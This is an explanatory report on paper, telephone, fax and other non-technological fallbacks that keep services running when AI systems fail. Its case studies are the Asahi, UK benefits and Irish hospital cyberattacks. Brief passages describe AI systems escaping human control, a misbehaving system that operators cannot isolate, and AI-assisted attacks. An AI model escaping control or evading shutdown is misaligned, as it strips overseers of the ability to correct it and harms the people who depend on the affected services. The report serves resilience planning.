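# Non-technological sources of societal resilience against advanced AI failures

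## What a non-technological fallback is and how to judge one

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep essential services running during it, and recover afterwards. Planners have long applied the idea to floods, epidemics and blackouts. In AI policy, it concerns the harm that remains after developers have done what they can to make their systems safe. Hospitals, banks, power companies and voters have to cope when an AI system breaks down, or when it works as built but an attacker uses it.

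A fallback is another way to deliver a service when people lose the normal one. A shop whose card terminal is dead can take cash, and a hospital whose records system is down can write results on paper and have staff carry them by hand. "Non-technological" is a loose name, since paper, cash, telephones and hand-operated substation switches are all technologies. None of these fallbacks depends on anyone building a better AI system for defence.

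Much current planning depends on defensive technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes helping institutions recover from disruption among its goals for resilience, but also shifting the balance between attack and defence in favour of defenders, often by developing AI systems that specialise in defence. For example, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts. But relying on such systems alone is risky, because whatever disables or misleads the main system may do the same to an AI defence.

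### Four kinds of fallback

An analog fallback works without the computer system it replaces. Examples include paper forms, voice calls, cash and hand counts. These are usually slow, so an organisation that uses them enters degraded operation, meaning it still serves people but at reduced speed, volume or quality.

Manual override is the ability of people to take control from an automated system and run the process themselves. It requires equipment that people can still operate by hand when the software fails, and someone within reach who knows how to operate it. People lose that skill if automation does the work for long enough.

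Institutional redundancy exists where two or more separate organisations or procedures can do or check the same job. Examples include a second payment network and an auditor who works from the original receipts. The duplication looks like an unnecessary expense in years when nothing fails.

A community trust network is a group of people who know and rely on each other enough to give help and check information without an official channel. In a power cut, they know which neighbour needs an electric oxygen machine. If a caller claims to be a grandson who urgently needs money, they know whom to ring before paying.

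These kinds overlap. A hand count of paper ballots by an independent office is analog in its method and institutional in its purpose, and a utility's manual override may depend on reaching two retired engineers by phone.

### The failures a fallback may have to meet

The simplest failure is an outage. A data centre goes down, or a company withdraws its AI service or changes the model behind it, and customers notice at once. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes a less obvious cause. A data centre runs many customers' systems side by side, and an operator trying to stop a misbehaving one may be unable to tell it from the rest. Shutting down the whole data centre would then cut off all the other customers too.

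The same error made by many copies of a model is harder to catch than an outage, because nothing stops working. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a study of financial firms in the United Kingdom, calls this silent degradation. In its example, a lender moves into a new group of customers, and the model that scores their loan applications gets steadily worse at judging them. The model still answers every application on time, so monitors that look only for outages detect no problem. No fallback can start until somebody notices the error, so a fallback needs an independent check to go with it.

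In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses. Shelby reports that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned in May 2026 that the most advanced models already exceed a skilled human practitioner in cyber capability, while working faster and at lower cost. Attacks test a fallback more harshly than accidents do, because an intruder can look for the backups.

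Large amounts of convincing false content make it harder for people to find out what is true. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses elections as an example. Fabricated recordings can impersonate candidates or misinform people about when and where to vote. Once the public believes that nobody can tell fake recordings from real ones, a politician can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Another detection program may help, but so may a local official or newspaper that people already trusted.

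Loss of control usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Fallbacks such as paper forms can reduce the harm done by switching things off, though they cannot restore control of such a system. Plans to shut down networks or power need these fallbacks because officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that also stops the hospitals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider meaning, in which being in control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People can then lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, through disruption, even if no AI system takes control of it. On that definition, a grocer's paper order book already guards against a small loss of control. The wider sense helps people notice ordinary harms, but it groups very different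 events under one name, and the narrower sense is safer when the subject is switching AI off.

The last case is slow dependence, which has no single day of failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how incentives could pull the economy, culture and the state away from human preferences. The end point, in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote, is a population "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Bernardi and colleagues sketch how an institution might get there without anyone intending harm. AI systems look cheaper or better than human decision-makers, so managers rely on them more. The systems' work then becomes too hard for people to check, and managers bring in AI auditors. Each step also weakens fallbacks by removing some of the people who could do the job unaided.

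### Where fallbacks fit among other safeguards

Most proposals for managing AI risk aim to influence which capabilities exist and who gets them. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions and expect them to become less effective as the price of building a given model falls. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They propose complementing these interventions with adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from AI without changing which systems exist or how widely they have spread. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

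Adaptation can act at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details private. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff or requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. Analog fallbacks and manual override are mostly remedies. Bernardi and colleagues name backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting a power grid, and rerunning a manipulated election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Institutional redundancy and trust networks can also be defences, since a second signature or a phone call to a relative may prevent the harm. Bernardi and colleagues use their examples to illustrate the framework and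 don't claim that any particular measure works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by what they do: some resist a shock, some absorb it by keeping critical functions going, some help recovery, and some adapt society to the next one. Fallbacks mainly help with absorbing shocks and recovering from them. Examples include offline copies of data that let the victim of a cyberattack rebuild without paying a ransom, and processes that keep a human involved so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails. But the report's experts found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks, and they drew their examples from events that did not involve AI. Cyberattacks, blackouts and disasters are therefore the best available tests of these fallbacks, though an AI failure may be faster, more widespread or harder to notice.

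Fallbacks would matter little if prevention worked well enough. Jackson doubts that it will, drawing on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a study of disasters in plants, ships and aircraft. Perrow traced these disasters to two properties. The first is interactive complexity, in which small failures combine in ways no designer imagined. For example, one fault starts a fire and another happens to silence the alarm. The second is tight coupling, in which processes run fast, operators cannot stop them or isolate the failed part, and there is no other way to keep production going. Perrow held that where both are present, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. Jackson argues that we should expect "normal AI accidents" when fast, unpredictable AI agents are added to systems that are already complex.

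This is an argument by analogy, and it does not estimate how often such accidents will occur. Perrow observed that a university or research laboratory can absorb failures that would wreck a chemical plant, because it has slack, time to spare and other ways to get things done. The purpose of a fallback is to supply some of that slack. Perrow also warned that each added alarm or safety device may create new interactions, which is a reason to prefer backups that are simple and separate from the main system.

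### Why a different kind of backup beats a second copy

Engineers call the event that defeats a backup a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Rausand and Lundteigen teach their engineering students in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that these failures matter because they can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry has led the work on them since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

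Suppose a service has two backups, each of which fails on 1% of the occasions when people need it. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1% of 1% of occasions, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from something the two share, such as a power supply or a faulty software update. The standard way to handle this is the beta-factor model, which splits the failures of each component into those it suffers alone and those that take down the whole group. If *p* is the chance that one backup fails and *β* is the shared portion of its failures, then

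P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.01 and *β* at 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The sum is 0.001081, about 1 in 925. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so adding more identical backups hardly helps. A third lowers the chance that all of them fail only to about 1 in 999, while the chance for three unrelated backups would be 1 in a million.

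*β* depends on how well the engineers have separated the parts. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. They use 20% to represent poor separation and 50% as a stress test. The table applies the formula to those values, with *p* at 1%. Its last column shows how unreliable an entirely unrelated backup could be and still work as well as the second copy when paired with one of the originals.

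| Shared portion of failures (*β*) | Two copies fail together | An unrelated backup does as well if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% of the time |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 2% of the time |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 11% of the time |
| 20% | 1 in 484 | 21% of the time |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 50% of the time |

The main case for non-technological fallbacks is that they can fail for different reasons than the systems they back up. A paper procedure that fails one time in ten, independently of the main computer system, protects a service slightly better than a second computer system that fails one time in a hundred but shares a tenth of its failures with the first. This comparison treats a backup as either working or not, but a working paper procedure may carry only part of the load.

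AI systems seem to share a large portion of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

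Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Part of the gap is harmless, since a badly matched applicant should rank low at every firm, but it also shows that a second opinion adds little when it comes from a similar source.

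Later work also suggests that different AI models tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and found 17 problems (5.2%) that every model failed. That was about two and a half times what the similarity between pairs of models would predict, though an estimate based on 17 problems is rough. Voting among models cannot help on a question they all miss, and it may not help on other questions either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Buying models from two companies does not guarantee that they will fail independently either.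 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that a different provider or architecture is only a weak sign of independence.

These are examination questions, so they can't directly give a value of *β* for a hospital or a power grid. Some of the overlap probably arises because some questions are hard. That is little reassurance to someone choosing a backup, because the main system is most likely to need help with hard cases.

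Human and paper fallbacks can lose their independence too. If a clerk copies an AI system's wrong answer onto a paper form, the form repeats the mistake, and ten officials who consult the same chatbot provide something closer to one independent opinion than ten. Sometimes a cause outside both the main system and its fallback disrupts them together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

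### Five questions to ask of any fallback

One way to judge a fallback is by how much of the normal service it can provide. It may serve everyone slowly, or only the most urgent cases, and how much it can handle often changes with demand. Surge capacity is the extra work it can take on when everyone needs it at once. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first enquiries, with a staffed contact centre behind it. The centre is a sound fallback as long as it can take the whole load. When the assistant works well, the firm is tempted to shrink the centre, and the lost capacity goes unnoticed until the assistant stops.

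One test of a fallback is how quickly it starts. Financial regulators in the United Kingdom require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear. A fallback that starts after that point is too late. AI makes timing harder because degradation has no obvious start. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how wrong a model's output may become before staff treat it as having failed, and that they keep testing the output against known answers.

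One test of a fallback is how long it can last. Paper and overtime can get an office through a weekend, but over several weeks staff tire, stocks run down, and forms pile up for somebody to type in later. Most plans assume that the main system will come back soon, which holds for an ordinary outage but might not for a loss of control over an AI system.

One test of a fallback is whether it could fail for the same reason as the main system. This may not be clear from its name. Many telephones now run over the internet, and a contact list meant for use on paper is no help if the only copy was on the server. Two separate organisations may rent computing from one supplier or rely on the same few specialists.

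A fallback should be judged partly on how it will be maintained, because people forget how to use it, staff leave, and budgets go elsewhere. Keeping a manual mode alongside AI automation has a cost, as Jackson concedes, and the manual mode will be less efficient when people use it. The benefit of resilience is spread across society, so no single organisation has much reason to pay for it. Public money has been modest. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems came to at most £4 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes that includes technical solutions to AI resilience.

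An organisation can lose a fallback in this way and still believe it has one. Shelby calls this a "fictional" fallback, one that exists on paper although the organisation has closed down the manual process or let it wither. A fallback is real if the manual process has staff who can still do the work without the AI system and who practise often enough to stay able. A bank that replaces its rule-based check on suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old rules no longer has that fallback, even if its risk register lists it. Shelby's cases are stylised examples from finance, so they are not evidence of how common fictional fallbacks are. He proposes exercising fallbacks before anyone needs them and treating a fictional one as a serious finding in its own right.

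## Paper, fax and telephone after the Asahi and British benefits cyberattacks

Asahi, which brews Japan's best-selling beer, took orders by hand for nine weeks after a cyberattack in September 2025. Fourteen months later, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, forced claimants to use the telephone and local offices. In both cases, defenders switched off services to stop the attack from spreading, and staff and customers had to manage without them until engineers could show that the systems were safe.

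### How Asahi took orders by hand

According to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026), an intruder entered Asahi's network through equipment at one of its sites about ten days before anyone noticed. The intruder used a password weakness to gain administrator rights, then explored the servers, mainly after business hours. At about 7 a.m. on Monday 29 September 2025, systems began to fail and staff found encrypted files. The cause was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment to unlock it.

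Four hours later the company cut the links between about 300 sites, closed remote access, disconnected from the internet and isolated its main data centre. The ransomware had encrypted only several servers and some employees' computers, but the shutdown made every business system in the data centre inaccessible. Asahi also suspended its backup system to protect the stored copies, which it later used to rebuild.

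Ordering and shipping stopped at Asahi after the cyberattack. Two days later, the company made some emergency shipments, with employees typing in the details themselves, a spokeswoman told AP. Employees visited customers to collect orders and took others by telephone and fax (Newsweek, *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?*, 2026). One wholesaler faxed handwritten orders to Asahi, which faxed him back when the lorries were ready to leave the factory. Kenji Hamada, president of the group's Japanese business, said ruefully that the company had gone back to the Showa era, which ended in 1989.

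Soft-drink shipments resumed on 3 October, according to Best's *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (2025). *Super Dry maker Asahi aims to restore logistics by February following cyberattack* (The Star, 2025) reported that six factories restarted production in the week after the attack. Electronic ordering came back on 2 December for the food company and on 3 December for beer and soft drinks. Delivery times returned to normal by February 2026.

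The method was only partly analog. Staff tracked orders on spreadsheets and made heavy use of generative AI to run the manual shipments, according to 生田 (2026), *〈相次ぐ不正アクセス〉*, in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. That was sensible when they had lost an ordering system, but in an AI outage the same workaround could depend on the service that had failed.

### How much beer the manual orders moved

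Asahi published its sales as a percentage of the same period a year earlier, which gives a rough measure of how much of its normal business the manual fallback could handle. Staff processed orders by hand throughout October and November. The last column also includes December, when electronic ordering was running again for most of the month.

| Company | October 2025 | November 2025 | October to December 2025 |
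|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi Breweries | just over 90% | upper 70s | low 80s |
| Asahi Soft Drinks | about 60% | mid-70s | about 70% |

These figures are for revenue, so they also reflect changes in price and demand. Even so, a company that had lost its ordering system used paper, telephones and spreadsheets to keep sales between about 60% and 90% of their usual level for two months, which is a good result.

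Beer did well in October because Asahi resumed shipments of its flagship, Super Dry, relatively early, while the soft-drinks company had several major products to restart, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025). Staff working by hand can ship a large volume of one product more easily than small volumes of many. The food company's results complicate this explanation. It was handling 944 items by December, against 107 for beer and 350 for soft drinks, yet its sales for the quarter held up best, at about 90% of the year before.

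Best (2025) reported in *Asahi books another monthly sales decline* that alcohol sales fell faster in November than in October, although staff had by then had weeks of practice with the fallback. This may be partly because companies and families in Japan send gifts at the end of the year. According to Just Food, Asahi cited restrictions on gift shipments before that period. The fallback had little capacity for extra orders, so it handled a smaller share of the trade as the busy season approached.

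The attack cost Asahi just under ¥40 billion. About ¥20 billion was profit lost to lower sales, and about ¥17 billion was recovery costs and other exceptional losses (生田, 2026). In that interview, *〈あの時アサヒに何が〉*, chief executive Atsushi Katsuki said the company had kept the damage to a level from which it could recover.

This figure leaves out costs to others. Bloomberg's *Japan Faces Beer Crunch After Cyberattack Hobbles Asahi's Output* (2025) reported that, within days, convenience-store chains warned customers of shortages. The owner of an Osaka liquor shop told a broadcaster that "in a way, it was hell", with sales down by around 20%.

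Asahi could keep beer moving with paper, but it could not keep its accounts that way. In its *Business Progress Update in View of the Delayed FY2025 Results Announcement* (2026), Asahi Group Holdings reported that in February 2026 it still could not determine accurate revenue or profit for its Japanese and East Asian business. It published its annual results five months late. No fallback could undo the theft of data either. By February the company had confirmed the exposure of personal information about roughly 115,000 people, most of them at its business partners.

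Asahi Group Holdings promised in *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) to redesign its backups and continuity plans. The longer list of measures it issued three months later covers networks, passwords, monitoring and staff training. It includes drills in restoring systems but nothing to keep staff practised in taking orders by hand, so the skill they gained in 2025 may decay.

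### How the British benefits attack unfolded

Reports differ on when the British outage began. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, reports that DWP took its services offline on Thursday 26 November 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), relying on the Guardian, gives Friday 27 November. The most likely explanation is that the shutdown happened overnight. Staff detected the incident on Thursday night, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). At 8.11 on Friday morning, DWP (2026) announced that it had already taken some online services down as a precaution. It spoke only of a "cyber incident" that morning and confirmed an attack on Saturday.

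The shutdown covered Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), the state pension, disability benefits and several others. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not open their online journals, where they report changes and exchange messages with staff.

On Monday 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the attackers had used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham first said "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools, then said the government was confirming it. He did not say what the AI did, including whether it helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. His office said more cautiously that the evidence "suggested" AI. The government has named neither a suspect nor the agency that made the assessment.

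The case therefore shows how a public service copes with a fast attack, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A department that borrows staff from another organisation during an attack depends on that organisation not being under attack in the same week.

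Universal Credit returned on Wednesday 2 December, six days after the attack. Pensions and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, were still offline that day, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of news coverage. *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026) reported that the department still could not check new claimants' identities online. The next day, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported the department's warning that access might come and go at first. By 7 December ministers were telling Parliament that Universal Credit was back, but they did not announce the return of the other services.

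### What telephones and Jobcentres could do for claimants

The department kept making its regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, while the public websites were down. Staff could not have replaced those payments with paper. Even at one minute each, writing out 2.5 million payments would occupy about 6,000 people for a seven-hour day. Millions of people received their money because the department had divided its systems in a way that spared the payment process from the shutdown, not because of telephones.

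During the outage, claimants used in-person and telephone services for tasks they normally do on the website. The clearest official account is in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a written answer that Lilian Greenwood gave for the department on 7 December. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month. Staff asked them to bring their earnings figures to a local Jobcentre office, or a case manager phoned them for the figures. Greenwood said this allowed the department to process their payments as usual.

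Her answer implies that staff could still enter or use earnings figures after the public lost the website. Asahi's employees had lost their business systems as well, so they had to rebuild the whole process by hand. At DWP, people had to replace only the exchange between claimants and the department, which was a much smaller job, although it involved far more customers.

*If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, guidance for claimants from the charity Citizens Advice, shows where the fallback was weak. The table combines the guidance with Greenwood's answer.

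| Task | What people could do without the website | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report self-employed earnings | Visit a Jobcentre or answer a case manager's call | One conversation for each claimant |
| Report another change | Ring the department | The caller had to get through |
| Start a Universal Credit claim | Try daily, then ask for the claim to run from the first attempt | Help could come late |
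| Claim one of three disability benefits | Ring the department | No backdating |
| Report a death to several departments at once | Keep trying online | No substitute for the single report |

Backdating can make up for a late claim, but claimants still go without the money during the delay. It was not available for the three disability benefits, so claimants who could not get through by telephone risked losing money permanently. Citizens Advice told callers to write down when they rang and how long they waited. It told those reporting a change to note also what they said and to whom, in case the report was lost. The department promised not to penalise anyone who missed an obligation because of the attack. That promise costs little and reduces the number of people who need to ring at once.

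The department put extra staff on its helplines, but nobody has shown whether they were enough. Steve Darling, an opposition MP, asked how many payments of each type the department had missed each day since 26 November. Stephen Timms, replying for the department in a second answer published by UK Parliament, gave no figures for missed payments, calls or waiting times. He repeated that regular payments were unaffected and told anyone with a problem to ring the helplines during normal hours.

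Such lines could fill quickly. If 1% of Universal Credit claimants rang on the same day and each call took ten minutes, answering them would take about 2,000 people working seven hours without a break. The real number of callers may have been lower, because most claimants have nothing to report on a given day and their money was arriving anyway. A month-long outage would have been much harder to handle, since every self-employed claimant would have needed a call or a visit.

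Criminals can also exploit the telephone. The department warned that it would never send messages asking for bank details, while its own case managers were ringing people to ask about their income. Claimants cannot easily tell such a call from a fraudulent one, particularly if the fraudster uses a cloned voice. Asking people to come to a Jobcentre, or to ring back on a published number, avoids that problem but takes more of everyone's time.

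DWP had one advantage over Asahi, because its staff were already using its Jobcentres and telephone lines every day before the attack. Greenwood said the department had followed "well-rehearsed plans". Asahi had to set up its manual process after the failure, and two days passed before the first emergency shipments left. A fallback that handles some ordinary work all year is less likely to deteriorate, as long as the organisation keeps funding it.

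Benefit claimants also had fewer alternatives than Asahi's customers, who could buy another beer if they couldn't find Super Dry. A disabled person who cannot reach the department has nowhere else to apply. Keeping most of the service running with a narrower range, as Asahi did, would be a poor standard for benefits if the people left out had no other income.

### Plans on paper

In October 2025, about two weeks after the attack on Asahi, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep their plans for responding to a cyberattack on paper or otherwise offline. It said the plans should cover how teams would communicate without work email.

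The Asahi shutdown shows the value of keeping a plan on paper. Once the company had cut its network and isolated its data centre, a plan on a shared drive would have been as unreachable as the ordering system. Asahi also had to rebuild the route for its email before staff could use it normally. A printed sheet with customers' telephone numbers, the products to ship first and the names of the people allowed to decide costs almost nothing. An AI-assisted intruder can read or delete files on a server but can't alter a page in a locked cupboard.

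A printed plan goes out of date as customers and staff change, and it still needs drivers, phone operators and order clerks to carry it out. It may be most useful in the first hours, when people have to agree on what to do before anyone has set up another way to communicate.

### Whether old equipment protects anyone

Asahi's recovery has led some commentators to ask whether Japan's continued use of fax machines is an asset. Newsweek cites surveys by a Japanese industry association in which the share of people in Japan who use fax at work fell from 49.7% in financial year 2020 to 37.9% in financial year 2025. The association found higher shares abroad, with 69% in the United States in 2023 and 50.7% in Germany in a later survey. In 2025, 74% of American hospitals surveyed by the government often or sometimes sent patient records by mail or fax.

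The decline in Japan matters because an order by fax needs a machine at both ends. If fax users were scattered at random, the chance that both sides of a transaction had a machine would have fallen from about 25% to about 14% in those five years. Trading partners are not matched at random, and drinks wholesalers may well keep their machines longer than most. But a company can maintain its own fax line and still lose the fallback because its customers have thrown their machines away. Telephones do not have this problem yet, so they are a better basis for a plan that has to reach everybody.

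Having fax machines did not prevent the attack on Asahi, and the machines can themselves be vulnerable. Many modern ones are built into office printers connected to the company's network. In 2018, researchers at the security firm Check Point demonstrated flaws in certain HP all-in-one printers that could give an attacker control of the device and potentially access to the wider network. Internet fax services carry many of the same risks as email.

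A company that relies on fax would need machines on telephone lines separate from its network, because disconnecting the network, as Asahi did within four hours, could also disable any machine connected to it.

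## Hospitals that went back to paper

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. Its hospitals treated patients using paper forms and mobile phones while engineers spent four months restoring the systems. Asahi and the British benefits department also shut down their own systems, but delays are more dangerous in hospitals, where some patients need a blood test within an hour.

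### What Ireland lost

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides public healthcare to about five million people and has 54 acute hospitals. Its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The review found that an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email on 18 March. The intruder spent eight weeks inside the network and released the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of their IT environment.

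The HSE then shut down all its IT systems and disconnected its national network from the internet. Doctors and nurses lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and scans. Email and networked telephones stopped too, so staff used mobiles, analogue lines and fax machines, or walked over to talk to each other.

The shutdown disrupted even hospitals that had kept the attacker out. Two days earlier, Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). PwC, which identifies hospitals only by letter, says the hospital that gave this warning prevented an attack on its own network. It still lost its radiotherapy service, as did the other public centres. Some hospital staff complained that the HSE had disconnected national systems without considering how much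 hospitals depended on them. Officials who had to cut off a dangerous AI system in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

By that morning 31 of the 54 acute hospitals had cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, the attack did not affect the ambulance service, and the online vaccination system was offline for only a few hours.

### How the wards ran on paper

During the fallback to paper, a clinician ordered a blood test by filling in a form by hand, and someone carried it to the laboratory with the sample. Laboratory staff typed in the details and ran the test, and someone carried the result back on paper. The hospital could still analyse blood, but it could no longer send orders and results electronically. Each extra step took time and gave someone another chance to copy a number wrongly.

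Staff listed free beds on whiteboards and on laptops disconnected from the network. They gave patients temporary record numbers and later had to match these to the permanent ones. Staff at one hospital could not see the appointment list and did not know how to deal with patients who arrived without their letters. A surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation.

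Four maternity hospitals with electronic records switched to paper charts during an outage. They had planned for a short interruption, such as a software upgrade. The new paper charts had no patient history in them, so the longer the outage lasted, the more often staff had to make decisions without knowing what had happened earlier in a pregnancy.

PwC concluded that services that still relied on paper records were arguably the best able to carry on. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. Radiotherapy departments had gone paperless, and all five public centres stopped treating patients (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022, *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*). PwC took the contrast as a sign of how much the health service still had to modernise. It did not recommend staying on paper,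 but urged the HSE to build fallbacks into the new systems.

| Service | What staff did during the outage | What they could not replace |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Treated patients with paper notes | Patients' histories and earlier scans |
| Blood tests | Carried forms and results by hand | Normal speed, and some accuracy |
| Maternity records | Started paper charts | Notes from earlier in the pregnancy |
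| Chemotherapy | Carried on much as before | Courses that had to run alongside radiotherapy |
| Scans | Copied images onto CDs | Shared access to images, for four months |
| Radiotherapy | Sent the most urgent patients to private centres | Treatment in public centres, for up to 11 working days |

### Why radiotherapy stopped

Radiotherapy patients usually receive their dose in daily portions, called fractions, over several weeks. The treatment machine must receive an electronic plan specifying where to aim and how much radiation to deliver, so staff cannot replace this step with paper.

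The attack interrupted treatment for 513 patients. Their doctors could not look up who they were, how to contact them or how many fractions of radiotherapy they had received. The health service asked patients through the national media to ring new telephone lines. Staff asked callers how many fractions they remembered having, rang family doctors and searched bins of confidential waste for notes. A list of all 513 names, telephone numbers and fraction counts would fill about 20 pages at 25 names to a page. Flavin and colleagues conclude, among other lessons, that departments should keep such details on a separate computer.

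Private hospitals, whose radiotherapy centres were unaffected, made up some of the lost capacity. The HSE had an agreement from January 2021 to use private hospitals during COVID-19 surges, and officials adapted it to cover cancer patients. Each patient who moved needed a new scan and treatment plan, which created a great deal of work for staff.

Delays matter most for cancers of the head, neck and cervix, where a longer course of treatment worsens the outcome. At a group of Dublin centres, these patients missed one to three working days of treatment. In Cork the median gap was six working days and the longest was 17. All five public centres were treating patients again by 30 May, but they were at half capacity when they began planning treatment for new patients in early June. Doctors treated people six days a week to make up the missed doses. Flavin and colleagues do not report whether the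 gaps affected survival.

### Recovery and preparation

The attackers posted a decryption key on 20 May, six days after the attack. Even with the key, engineers had decrypted only about 47% of the servers by 14 June. They finished the servers by 21 September, when 1,075 of 1,087 applications were running. PwC judged that without the key, the HSE would probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost data permanently, because it made offline tape copies only occasionally. The attackers used well-known techniques and did not target medical devices. A more capable attacker, perhaps one using AI, could have left hospitals on paper for much longer.

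When the systems came back, staff had to enter weeks of handwritten records. Some were duplicates, and others were incomplete or wrong. PwC found that many people had devised their paper methods without thinking about how the information would get into the computer.

The HSE had experience with many emergencies, including storms, a nurses' strike and the pandemic. Its planners had prepared for events that bring in more patients and assumed that the computers would keep working. They had no plan for a total loss of IT and had never held an exercise for one. Some hospitals had rehearsed working without a particular system, but their methods suited short outages. Some staff could not get at their continuity plans because nobody had printed them. Some hospitals told patients to come in unless they heard otherwise, while others told them to stay at home unless called.

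Staff made up for much of this by working long hours, after more than a year of pandemic work. Their effort provided surge capacity, but a health service cannot count on it for an outage of several months. According to the viewpoint article *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on fallback procedures after a successful attack.

### What paper costs in lives

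PwC found too little data to say how many Irish patients came to harm. Many records were still on paper, and reviewers could not easily separate the effects of the attack from those of the pandemic. The best estimate comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of ransomware attacks to claims on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

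Health economists have found that American hospitals often give extra treatment that does not improve patients' health, so it was not obvious beforehand whether a hospital that did less for a week would do patients much harm.

Attacked hospitals tended to be busier and less rural than others, so simply comparing them with unattacked hospitals could mislead. The researchers therefore compared how each attacked hospital changed from before the attack to during it with how two other groups of hospitals changed over the same weeks. The first group was hospitals in the same state but a different local market, which excluded neighbours that might be taking in the attacked hospital's patients. The second was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. No characteristic they measured consistently predicted when an attack would come, which makes it more likely that the attack itself caused any sudden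 change.

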